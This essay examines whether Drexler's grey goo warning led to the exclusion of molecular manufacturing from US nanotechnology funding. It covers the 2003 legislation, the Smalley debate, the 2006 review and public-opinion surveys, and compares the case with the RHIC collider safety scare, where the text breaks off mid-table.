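In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler estimated that the parts of a replicator, including a simple computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms. He then assumed a billion, to leave a wide margin for error. A replicator that handles a million atoms per second would need 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to copy itself. Bacteria take roughly as long under good conditions.

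Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough time for 36 rounds of copying. Every copy also makes copies, so the number of machines doubles in each round. After 36 rounds there are 2³⁶ machines, or about 69 billion.

These would still be almost invisible. If the atoms are mostly carbon, 69 billion machines weigh about 1.4 milligrams. The alarming numbers come later:

| Time | Doublings | Number of machines | Combined mass, if made of carbon |
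|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 tonnes |
| 38 hours | 138 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | More than the Earth |

Drexler gave similar figures, with the replicators weighing a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two days. He then added that the bottle of chemicals would have "run dry long before".

The bottle is the most important assumption in the calculation. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, describes replicators sitting in a "special chemical bath" and absorbing what they need from it. The bath supplies fuel and raw material in a form the machines can use immediately. The calculation also assumes that fresh chemicals reach every machine, that waste heat escapes, and that the copies keep working. It shows how quickly doubling would exhaust any supply, but not whether replicators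 could survive outside the bottle.

Grey goo depends on Drexler's further claim, made elsewhere in the book, that tough, "omnivorous" artificial bacteria could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", at least if people had made no preparations. Such a machine would be much harder to design than one that floats in a bath of ideal chemicals, because it would have to find its own energy and break down wood, soil or flesh into usable parts. Real bacteria do this, and some can double about as fast as Drexler's replicator, but they soon run out of food or meet something that eats them. Drexler worried that machines might be too tough for the usual checks to work.

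For years nobody seems to have studied the rates and quantities involved in the grey goo scenario. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas published *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, which he described as a first effort at a quantitative analysis. "Ecophagy", the eating of an ecosystem, was his more technical name for grey goo. Freitas examined how fast replicators could consume the biosphere and what physical signs they would leave. The scenario became much better known soon afterwards, for other reasons.

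### From a book to a public fear

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. That April, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products might copy themselves. He had read *Engines of Creation*, and he took its warning much further than Drexler had. *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* (Ball, 2003) describes Joy as suggesting that people might voluntarily give up some technologies, or at least suspend research into them.

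The science writer Philip Ball thought that grey goo had hardly reached the public before this essay. Two years later, Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a thriller about swarms of bacteria-sized robots, brought the idea to a much larger audience and was a bestseller over Christmas 2002. By February 2003, the British science minister had admitted that grey goo was his main worry about nanotechnology, and the government had commissioned a safety study.

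In its September 2003 report on the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation also named Joy, Crichton and Prince Charles as people who had raised fears of a "gray goo" catastrophe. None of the three was a nanotechnology researcher. The committee also mentioned "less sensational concerns" about health and cited preliminary research in which inhaling large amounts of carbon nanotubes proved dangerous.

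Ball says that grey goo prompted some campaign groups to call for a halt to nanotechnology. But he also quotes a University of Toronto paper on ethics that refers to calls for a moratorium on "deployment of nanomaterials", the fine particles that companies were already putting into products. People worried about the particles' health effects could support such a moratorium without believing in replicators. Grey goo probably brought attention to the campaign, but evidence about toxic particles gave it a more practical demand.

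Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) reported growing fears among scientists that the public would reject nanotechnology as many Europeans had rejected genetically modified food. It warned researchers not to expect people to distinguish between kinds of nanotechnology, especially since scientists of every sort had used the label to win grants. To show the damage an unfounded fear could do, it cited Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had lost a research reactor after a leak that posed no health risk but frightened some prominent neighbours.

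Many researchers responded that Drexler's machines were a fantasy. Ball was confident that nobody was seriously trying to build them, and he quoted the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, who called assemblers "less the solution of a problem than the hope for a miracle". According to the Foresight Institute, scientists did not want the public to expect miracle machines from them, or to blame them for dangers they considered impossible. This account comes from Drexler's side, but it fits what his critics were saying.

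The grey goo warnings did not stop Congress from funding nanotechnology. Federal funding rose from $255 million in fiscal year 1999 to $774 million in 2003, and the administration asked for $849 million for 2004.

### How Congress changed the study

In early 2003, both chambers of Congress were considering bills to give the nanotechnology programme a basis in law. The provision for a study of molecular manufacturing came from the House of Representatives. Neither the Senate bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in January nor the version that the Commerce Committee approved included one.

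According to the House Committee on Science's (2003) report on the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, the committee held a hearing in April on nanotechnology's effects on society, where Foresight's president testified. On 1 May, Representative David Wu proposed an amendment requiring the National Academy of Sciences to study whether molecular-scale manufacturing was technically feasible, and the committee accepted it by voice vote. It also accepted an amendment from Representative Brad Sherman for a separate study of safety.

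Wu's study would have examined Drexler's proposal seriously. The House bill required the Academy to examine the current state of the technology, identify the main barriers, review relevant research, and try to reach a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, the Academy would estimate when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. The bill set aside no money for building anything, but a favourable report would have given Drexler's supporters something to show funders. The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's summary.

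Members of the two chambers then negotiated a common text, which the Senate passed on 18 November and President Bush signed on 3 December. In place of Wu's study, section 5(b) of the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) requires a study of the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly" for making materials and devices.

Unlike molecular manufacturing, self-assembly needs no machine to position the molecules. Chemists design molecules that join up by themselves when mixed, which Ball compares to shaking the parts of a watch in a jar and taking out a finished watch. Chemists could already do this in 2003, so The New Atlantis complained that the change had made the study useless. That is slightly too strong, because it was still uncertain how much could be manufactured by self-assembly. But a study of self-assembly alone would not answer Wu's question.

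The treatment of the dangers was quite different:

| Subject | House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing, within three years | Molecular self-assembly, in the first review, due by June 2005 |
| Safety study | Within six years | In the first review, due by June 2005 |
| Self-replicating machines and their release into nature | Included in the safety study | Included in the safety study |
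| "Distribution of molecular manufacturing development" | Included in the safety study | Removed |

Section 5(c) of the Act still required the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, to consider whether self-replicating machines called for standards or guidelines. Congress had even moved up the deadline for this work. It thus ordered a study of how to handle these machines but dropped the study of whether anyone could build the technology behind them, and it removed the words "molecular manufacturing" from both sections.

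The New Atlantis reports that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association for nanotechnology companies, admitted to a reporter that the Alliance had asked Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. McCain chaired the Commerce Committee and co-sponsored the final text, so his staff were well placed to arrange it. Wyden also told the Senate that the Alliance supported the amended bill (Congressional Record, 2003). But the account of the request is second-hand, and The New Atlantis wanted Congress to restore the study.

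The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, publicly mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed the study, but he was not neutral about the result. In *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, the Foresight Institute reproduces his answer to a US News journalist's question about the wording. He said neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". He allowed that the study might look at some aspects of molecular manufacturing, but doubted it, "knowing the parties influencing the study".

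The texts don't support the same journalist's suggestion that someone had cleverly replaced "self-replication" with "self-assembly". Wu's feasibility study never mentioned self-replication, and the safety study, which did, kept the term. The negotiators therefore failed to remove every trace of grey goo from the law, if that was their aim, but they did remove the part that might have made Drexler's research respectable.

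Some senators did have grey goo in mind. John Sununu told the Senate that people feared nanotechnology might "spiral out of control" and that tiny machines might attack human beings. He thought these dangers were "remote and avoidable" and that the bill gave such issues more emphasis than they needed, but he let the bill proceed.

The Act authorised about $3.68 billion over the fiscal years 2005 to 2008, with the yearly total rising from about $810 million to just over $1 billion. The National Science Foundation could receive up to $1.73 billion and the Department of Energy up to $1.46 billion, with the rest shared by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency. These amounts were ceilings, and Senator Hillary Clinton pointed out that researchers would not get "an extra dime" unless Congress also provided the money in its annual budgets.

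These sums did not prevent an agency from funding work on molecular manufacturing, but Drexler's supporters had lost their best chance of an official judgement that such work was worth funding. In *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), the website Nanotechnology Now urged its readers to ask their representatives for the missing study. The New Atlantis argued that the omission was also unfair because Drexler's vision had excited politicians in the first place. During the House debate in November, Representative Michael Burgess had looked forward to "an age of self-replication", a phrase that fits Drexler's vision better than it fits products such as stain-resistant trousers.

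### The exchange with Smalley

On 1 December 2003, two days before the President signed the Act, *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange of letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley. Smalley was a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University and a leading advocate of nanotechnology. The exchange came too late to influence the bill, but Smalley had already set out his two main objections in *Scientific American* in 2001.

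Smalley called the first objection "fat fingers". When atoms form a bond, their neighbours move too, and he argued that an assembler would have to control all of these atoms at once. It would need many tiny fingers, but the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so too few of them would fit in a space about a nanometre across.

The second objection, "sticky fingers", was that the atoms in the machine's fingers would tend to bond with the atom they were carrying, so the machine might be unable to release it in the right place.

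Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In his designs, a machine would hold a reactive molecule against the object under construction, in a position where the desired reaction would occur. Ordinary chemical forces would control the neighbouring atoms. He pointed out that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, assemble these complicated molecules without fingers.

Smalley used this comparison against Drexler. If the assembler contained something like a ribosome or an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a particular reaction), it would presumably have to work in water, as those do. It could then make only what chemistry in water allows, which would rule out many of the materials Drexler had promised. Smalley asked what chemistry the assembler would use if it did not work in water.

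Drexler answered that his machines would work in a vacuum, without needing water or enzymes, and would control reactions by positioning the molecules mechanically. Smalley countered that pushing two molecules together does not usually make them react as intended, and that a computer program cannot simply direct atoms into place.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was criticising a machine that Drexler had not designed. Smalley's question about chemistry was much harder to answer. Drexler needed a large set of reactions that would work reliably under mechanical control, and he had calculations but very little experimental evidence. Researchers at IBM had arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name, but dragging atoms across a surface is much easier than building a solid object one chemical bond at a time.

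The New Atlantis concluded that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since 1992, so critics should stop dismissing him. This puts the burden of proof on the critics, but funders usually put it on the applicant, and Drexler could not yet meet it. An independent study would have been a sensible way to find out which reactions were plausible and which experiments to try first, but Congress had just replaced that study with a different one.

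In his last letter Smalley turned from chemistry to the effects of Drexler's warnings. He had read essays by schoolchildren who took self-replicating machines for granted and worried about what they would do. He accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children", and insisted that the "monster" would never exist. The New Atlantis treats this as an emotional appeal from someone who had run out of scientific arguments. That seems unfair, since Smalley had made several, but the children's fears had no bearing on whether the machines were possible. Smalley disliked Drexler's ideas both because he thought they were wrong and because he thought they were giving the public a frightening picture of his own field.

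### What Drexler took back

In June 2004, the Institute of Physics announced a paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate of molecular manufacturing, in a press release headlined "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths". In the paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", they argued that manufacturers would have no reason to build anything like a runaway replicator, because machines that do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient.

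"Safe exponential manufacturing" instead proposed a factory small enough to stand on a desk. Vast numbers of tiny machines, all fixed in place, would turn purified chemicals into small parts, and larger machinery would put the parts together. Such a factory could help make another, so production could still grow very quickly, hence the "exponential" in the title. But the machines could not wander off or feed on plants. The replicators Drexler described in 1986 had also needed a bath of special chemicals, but they floated about in it like microbes, and it was easy to imagine them escaping.

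This was only a partial retraction. Drexler called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" but said that no physical law forbids runaway replication. Someone could still build a dangerous replicator on purpose, though with difficulty. He now thought the chief danger was what people would deliberately do with powerful manufacturing, including making weapons, in a world of economic and military rivalry. Journalists found this position hard to summarise. Drexler complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* had quoted him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology, then described a far more serious danger two sentences later.

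The correction also came late. By Drexler's account, studies of molecular manufacturing had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier. Between then and the correction, Joy wrote his essay, Crichton published his novel, and Congress passed the Act. Most of the public therefore learned about grey goo after Drexler and his colleagues had begun to move away from the designs that inspired it.

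When people asked Drexler what he would do differently, he said he would have avoided the catchy name "grey goo". He thought fewer people would have noticed "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also have described desktop factories sooner, so that people would imagine a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet instead of a swarm.

The duller name might well have spared Drexler some trouble, but it would also have weakened the warning, and he had included the scenario to make readers think about risk. The second change seems more useful because it would have corrected the public's idea of the technology itself. He could hardly have made it in 1986, when he was still proposing microscopic replicators, but he could have promoted the new picture much harder after 1992.

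He did not regret raising the subject. He still thought it would have been "irresponsible" to describe nanotechnology's benefits without discussing its risks. He wanted the discussion to continue, but to focus less on accidents and more on deliberate misuse.

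## Whether the grey goo warning caused the exclusion

Drexler's supporters partly blame grey goo for the lack of funding for molecular manufacturing. They think scientists feared a public panic, so the people who ran US nanotechnology disowned the whole line of research to protect their budgets. In early 2010, Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that Drexler's version of nanotechnology had driven critics such as Joy and Crichton to warn of "nanotech nightmares", and that mainstream researchers hated having their work confused with his.

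There is some evidence that the grey goo warning caused the exclusion. Smalley accused Drexler of scaring children, and a senator brought up runaway machines during the debate on the 2003 Act. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, complained in its *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) that some promoters and researchers had criticised the institute for mentioning harmful uses at all. This evidence shows that the warnings annoyed influential people, but not that any agency turned down a proposal because of grey goo, and there are several other reasons why the money might not have come.

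### Doubts about the chemistry

Scientists doubted Drexler's machines long before the public had heard of grey goo. Few of them took the machines seriously when he testified to Congress in 1992, eight years before Joy's essay. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) also came about three months before the essay. Granqvist and Laurila treat its launch as the main sign that the broader, size-based meaning of "nanotechnology" had begun to take over. So the scare of 2000 to 2003 can't explain why the programme started out with other work. Some scientists were already distancing themselves from self-copying machines in the late 1990s, so fear may have played a part earlier, but disbelief alone would have been enough to keep the machines out of the programme.

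Drexler's reputation had other problems. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, the British physicist Richard Jones (2011) described him as well qualified but never really a member of the scientific communities whose work he discussed. Many people also associated him with cryonics, which means freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, and with transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology. These associations could have put off a grant reviewer who had never heard of grey goo.

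The way magazines presented the scientific disagreement may have made it look more settled than it was. Kaplan and Radin argue that trade magazines helped turn an uncertain question into a dispute between two opposed camps. *Chemical & Engineering News* published the letters between Drexler and Smalley as a "point-counterpoint" feature, and Kaplan, in *Bounding Nanotechnology*, a talk on the same exchange, stressed the role of journalism and editorial decisions. Such a feature needs one person for the idea and one against, which leaves no obvious place for a chemist who thinks some of the reactions would work but doesn't know which.

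In 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reported that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. According to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview by the US charity evaluator GiveWell, the Royal Society's short discussion of the subject cited only the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of George Whitesides. That is a thin basis for dismissing a line of research, but Smalley and Whitesides were eminent chemists with real objections that did not originate in a magazine.

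### Products and experiments

Companies had commercial reasons to prefer other research. The NanoBusiness Alliance, whose lobbying reportedly removed the molecular manufacturing study from the 2003 bill, represented businesses that wanted to sell products soon. If Drexler's vision had won over politicians, as The New Atlantis argued, these businesses benefited from his promises. But they would have gained little from an official study that might direct money towards products decades away, so they could have opposed it without worrying about grey goo. They could also have worried that talk of runaway machines would scare investors. The evidence about the Alliance's request doesn't show which of these motives mattered.

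It was also unclear what research an agency would fund. Jones thought *Engines of Creation* had added few specific details on which to base a laboratory research programme, and *Nanosystems* mostly analysed machines that nobody yet had the tools to build.

The closest experiments used the scanning tunnelling microscope, whose tip is sharp enough to move single atoms. In a reply to Keiper on The New Atlantis website, Jones wrote that researchers had done a lot of work on using the microscope to carry out chemical reactions, "no doubt" partly with NNI money, but that this had turned out to be harder and less useful than expected. Keiper's statement that no federal money went to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology may therefore be true of the goal but too strong for the techniques that might lead to it.

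### Whose programme was it?

Jones also rejects the idea that anyone took the NNI away from Drexler. He called it "hugely misleading at almost every point" to say that Feynman had a vision, Drexler popularised it, Congress paid for it, and chemists and materials scientists then hijacked the money.

In his version, nanotechnology grew out of many fields that already existed:

- precision engineering, for which Norio Taniguchi had coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974;
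- the manufacture of ever smaller electronic circuits;
- the chemistry of carbon clusters, for which Smalley shared a Nobel Prize;
- the study of surfaces, which produced the scanning tunnelling microscope.

The fields grouped under nanotechnology each had their own leaders and aims, and each had a reason to adopt the new name once governments funded work under it. Britain had started a nanotechnology programme in 1988, twelve years before the US National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI). Governments wanted a new industry to come after biotechnology and the internet, and universities increasingly wanted patents. Jones thinks these pressures imposed nanotechnology on scientists more than scientists created it.

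This is a good answer to the charge of theft, because most people who received NNI grants were continuing work they had begun for other reasons and owed Drexler nothing. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that politicians thought they were funding something else. Jones himself credits Drexler with making the word widely known and calls it "a serious mistake" to write him out of the history. Jones also took part in these arguments. He had advised a national funding agency, and in his book *Soft Machines* he had argued that Drexler drew the wrong lessons from biology, because machines that work in water at the nanoscale obey different rules from ordinary machinery.

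Jones's most useful point for judging the warning is that the split between Drexler and the mainstream "just isn't relevant" in China, Korea and Japan. He wrote that researchers there followed the technology where it led, and he estimated that the United States did only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research.

GiveWell found no focused effort to develop molecular manufacturing in 2015, which suggests that the difficulty of the research mattered more than American politics. If American fear of grey goo had been the main obstacle, a government with no stake in the quarrel could have funded the work and perhaps gained an enormous lead. Drexler and Phoenix later told GiveWell that a well-funded and agreed effort might succeed within a decade. Other governments aren't a perfect comparison, because the NNI prompted those in Europe and Asia to set up their own programmes, and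 they may have copied American ideas about what to include.

### The 2006 review

The best independent assessment of Drexler's proposal came from the review that Congress ordered in the 2003 Act, although Congress had asked only about self-assembly. The National Research Council committee held a workshop in February 2005 and readily concluded in *A Matter of Size* (2006) that self-assembly was feasible for both materials and devices, because factories already made membranes this way and used the process in making medical sensors.

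The committee then chose to consider the broader question of whether people could build manufacturing systems that make complex products with molecular precision. It had found no clear line between self-assembly and more elaborate processes, and simple self-assembly is seriously limited because it does not correct errors, so the more parts a product has, the more likely at least one will end up in the wrong place.

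Suppose each part has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong. A product with 10 parts will come out right about 99% of the time, one with 1,000 parts about 37% of the time, and one with 10,000 parts only about once in 22,000 tries. Living cells and factories avoid this by sorting parts, restricting how they can move and removing faulty ones. A serious study of complex molecular products therefore had to cover more than self-assembly, and the committee ended up considering much of what Congress had cut from its instructions.

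The committee neither endorsed nor rejected Drexler's proposal. His arguments used accepted science, and the committee identified no specific error in his calculations. But it had trouble evaluating his arguments because many of the key ideas had never been demonstrated in an experiment. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to then-current studies of space elevators. Rockets were later built and space elevators have not been, so both supporters and critics of Drexler could cite the comparison.

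The committee was fairly confident that manufacturers would eventually be able to arrange some structures with atomic precision. Researchers had already placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. If the smallest features in mass-produced circuits kept halving every five years, they would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, though the committee warned that many things could change this timeline.

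It concluded that no one could reliably predict how well Drexler's systems would work or which route for research was best. The unknowns were the range of chemical reactions the systems could use, how often they would make mistakes, how fast they would run and how much energy they would waste. These would determine whether a machine could make a computer or a building cheaply, or only a few molecules at great expense.

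The committee recommended funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations that linked to the abstract models and helped guide the long-term vision. It wanted researchers to identify the first critical experiments, look for directions biochemists were not already pursuing, and design tests valuable in themselves. It thought Drexler's arguments did not yet amount to "a research strategy or a research plan".

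Drexler summarised the review as finding that research in this direction "deserves support", and Keiper thought this was fair. The summary is fair but incomplete, because the committee recommended funding people with good experiments rather than a programme to build molecular factories.

### Did the money follow?

Keiper wrote in 2010 that the federal government had not funded even the exploratory experiments the committee had called for. Five years later, GiveWell put the NNI's annual budget at more than $1.5 billion. It found some relevant research with shorter-term aims, such as building shapes out of DNA, but no focused effort towards atomically precise manufacturing, the name Drexler now preferred. GiveWell's overview doesn't cover the past decade, so it can't show whether funders have since changed their minds.

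The experts GiveWell interviewed generally thought that some form of the technology was possible in principle. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, expected it to work only with a limited range of materials. Jones doubted that engineers could get from soft, biological machines to the hard ones in Drexler's designs. Drexler said the lack of agreement about feasibility was holding up progress. Jones mainly blamed the difficulty of the science, though he accepted that researchers had trouble getting grants for ambitious and uncertain projects. He estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly, which is a small amount compared with the NNI's budget.

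The review weakens the argument that Congress doomed molecular manufacturing by changing the study. A respected committee examined the subject anyway, took it seriously and recommended some funding, and there is little sign that much followed. But the review gave Drexler's proposal only about four pages and lacked the timetable and research agenda that the House bill had called for, which agencies could have used to invite proposals.

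### Was the public frightened?

In 2004, Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie of North Carolina State University ran the first nationally representative telephone survey of Americans' views on nanotechnology, with 1,536 respondents. They asked which of five risks was most important to avoid. The Foresight Institute reported the results as follows.

| Risk | Share who thought it most important to avoid |
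|---|---|
| Loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices | 32% |
| An arms race | 24% |
| Particles building up in the body | 19% |
| Economic disruption and lost jobs | 14% |
| Uncontrolled spread of self-copying robots | 12% |

Grey goo came last, less than two years after *Prey* was published. *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg, 2005), a review of 20 studies for a network of science museums, reports that 8% of respondents had read or talked about the novel. Exposure to the novel did not significantly predict how respondents weighed nanotechnology's risks against its benefits. About four in ten of all respondents thought the benefits were greater, and another four in ten thought the two were equal.

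Other surveys that Flagg reviewed gave similar results. In one from 2004, 16% of Americans agreed that nanotechnology might lead to the uncontrollable spread of self-copying robots, while 60% agreed that it might lead to a loss of privacy. In 2005, about three-quarters thought the government should be at least moderately involved in funding the research. The public seems unlikely to have punished Congress for a feasibility study.

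But these people knew little about the subject. *Let Us Prey* (McCray, 2013) cites a 2006 survey in which 42% of Americans had never heard of nanotechnology and another 27% knew just a little. McCray, a historian, was surprised that his father had heard of it, until he realised that his father had probably picked up McCray's copy of the novel *Prey* during a visit. Opinions based on so little knowledge might have changed quickly after an accident or a successful film.

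*Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology* (Cobb, 2005) describes an experiment within the 2004 survey that tested how easily people's views of nanotechnology would change. Cobb gave respondents different information before asking for their views. Specific risks and benefits influenced people more than general statements about the merits of science, but even these effects were modest. Flagg puts the largest changes at about 10%. People who heard about health risks thought nanotechnology was riskier, but still didn't think the risks outweighed the benefits.

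In a 2010 survey, Cobb and his colleagues asked 849 people about using nanotechnology to treat illness or improve human abilities. They showed some respondents a picture of an imaginary medical device, with or without a description of its purpose, and told some of them about possible health risks. NC State University's *Hiding Risks Can Hurt Public Support For Nanotechnology* reports that the risk information increased support among people who had already heard of nanotechnology and slightly reduced it among those who had not. The picture also alarmed people new to the subject.

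Cobb concluded that researchers should not be afraid to discuss risks. That seems right for ordinary health risks, but the survey didn't test a warning about the end of life on Earth. Other experiments are less encouraging. NC State University's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* describes work by Cobb and Patrick Hamlett in which learning about new technologies made people more "worried and cautious". Dan Kahan and colleagues (2009), in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, gave people balanced information and found that their reactions depended on their cultural outlook. They found no support for the idea that familiarity leads to approval. Kahan thought that earlier pollsters had confused cause and effect, since people who like technology tend to hear about it first.

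None of these studies found the panic that scientists had feared. Nerlich (2018) wrote in *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies* that nanotechnology never provoked the outcry academics had expected. She allows that academics' efforts to involve the public may have helped. Scientists may also have prevented an outcry by disowning Drexler, though people who had barely heard of nanotechnology can't have paid much attention to that.

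### Nanophobia-phobia

The warning could have caused the exclusion even if the public stayed calm, because officials and scientists may have acted on a fear of public fear. The Dutch researcher Arie Rip called this "nanophobia-phobia". In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), he discussed beliefs that people in the field acted on without checking them carefully. One was that the public greets a new technology with "wow" and later turns to "yuck". The chemist Vicki Colvin had told Congress in 2003 that genetically modified organisms had followed this path and offered a lesson for nanotechnology.

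Rip thought the history was wrong. *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006), a blog post on his article, explains that people had criticised genetic engineering from the beginning, so there was no early period of simple enthusiasm. The dispute in Cambridge over recombinant DNA supports him, since it took place two decades before modified food became a major controversy.

Rip found that much of the concern about public fear came from insiders and commentators. In *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, Jones considers Rip's most telling example to be the widespread belief among insiders that a film of *Prey* would cause a major backlash. Rip reported that even among the few people who read the book, more came away interested and positive. He had seen something similar in a 1982 study of chemists, which found that the public liked chemistry less than chemists did but much more than chemists expected.

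This makes the claim of Drexler's supporters more plausible, since it shows how grey goo could influence decisions without frightening many voters. Lawmakers in 2003 also didn't have Cobb and Macoubrie's results, so they had less reason to doubt what insiders told them. But Rip's evidence is about attitudes across the field, and it doesn't show that nanophobia-phobia determined what happened to a particular study or grant.

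### How much the warning explains

The grey goo warning probably explains very little of the lack of laboratory funding for molecular manufacturing. An agency that had never heard of the warning would still have needed a proposal with a convincing first experiment, and in 2006 a sympathetic committee could not find a research plan. Chemists' doubts and the difficulty of the work are enough to explain why the field received few grants and why other countries did not rush to pursue it.

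The grey goo warning may explain more of what happened to the feasibility study. A study needs no experiments and costs little, and chemists who were sure that Drexler was wrong might have welcomed an official report confirming it. Fear of bad publicity and a wish not to dignify an idea they thought was silly are therefore better reasons to oppose a study than technical doubt. The warning strengthened both, but the companies' interest in near-term products could have produced the same result without it.

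The exclusion may have resulted from the technology itself rather than from Drexler's warning. His 1986 plan depended on machines that copy themselves, so a reader could see the danger without being warned. If Drexler had not mentioned the risk, Joy or Crichton might well have raised it anyway, and he would then have had to explain why he had left it out.

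## Particle colliders: a doomsday scenario that cost no funding

Particle physics had its own doomsday scare in the summer of 1999, less than a year before Joy's essay made grey goo famous. Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, New York, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The machine strips gold atoms of their electrons and smashes the nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Physicists hoped to recreate, for an instant, the hot mixture of particles that filled the universe just after the Big Bang.

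*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) traces the scare to the letters page of *Scientific American*. After the magazine described the collider, a reader, Walter Wagner, asked whether it might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but added that it might conceivably make "strangelets", and that people might worry about these behaving like "ice-9", a substance that freezes the world's oceans in a Kurt Vonnegut novel. He said that disaster was also "not plausible", but reporters soon began calling. On 18 July, *The Sunday Times* in London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

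Berg and Drexler wanted people to prepare for a danger, whereas Wilczek was trying to reassure a reader. The collider scare is still a useful comparison because the feared disaster was at least as bad as grey goo, and the machine was ready to run.

### The laboratory's reply

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review the danger: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself. Jaffe, who thought the question absurd, told a student newspaper that the laboratory would look careless about safety if Marburger ignored it, but that people would assume there was a real problem if he appointed a committee.

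The committee reported in September 1999. In the 2000 revision of its paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three disasters.

The committee needed only a rough calculation to assess the risk of black holes. A mass M squeezed into a radius R becomes a black hole when 2GM/Rc² reaches 1, where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Even assuming that all the energy of a collision went into the smallest possible space, the committee got a value of only about 10⁻²².

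The second fear was a vacuum transition. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Here the committee relied on cosmic rays, particles from space that include heavy nuclei. It estimated that cosmic rays have produced about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies in the part of the universe from which a transition could have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing RHIC's total by the cosmic-ray total gives a risk of at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so the limit for collisions between gold nuclei is weaker, at 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

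*Probing the Improbable* (2008) objects that our survival so far is not enough evidence, because we might live in a universe where such disasters do happen and have been lucky. This is a serious problem for the vacuum argument, since nobody would be left to record such a disaster. It matters less for arguments about distant stars, because people on Earth could see those stars being destroyed.

The committee spent most of its effort on strangelets. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would also contain many strange quarks, and some theorists think that large amounts of such matter might be more stable than ordinary matter. For a strangelet to be dangerous, four things would have to be true:

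- strange matter is stable in bulk;
- lumps small enough for a collider to make last long enough to come to rest;
- a collision between heavy nuclei can actually produce one;
- its stable form has a negative electric charge.

Whether a strangelet would be dangerous depends on its charge. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei, gather a cloud of electrons and be harmless, like an unusual atom. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, capture electrons until it was negative again, and then absorb another. If nothing stopped this process, it would eventually turn the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

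The committee thought each condition unlikely. Strangelets are cold and loosely bound, while the collisions are extremely hot, so producing a strangelet in one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Under one model, which the committee considered generous, the chance of RHIC ever producing a typical dangerous strangelet was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Theory also suggested that older, less powerful machines were more likely to make strangelets, and experiments at those machines had found none.

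### The Moon and the supernovae

The committee also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays have hit its iron-bearing rock directly for about five billion years without turning it into strange matter. How much this proves depends on which collisions could make a dangerous strangelet.

| Collisions assumed to make strangelets | Highest risk over RHIC's ten years |
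|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ (1 in 50 billion) |
| Gold on iron, at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 500,000) |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 (no limit at all) |

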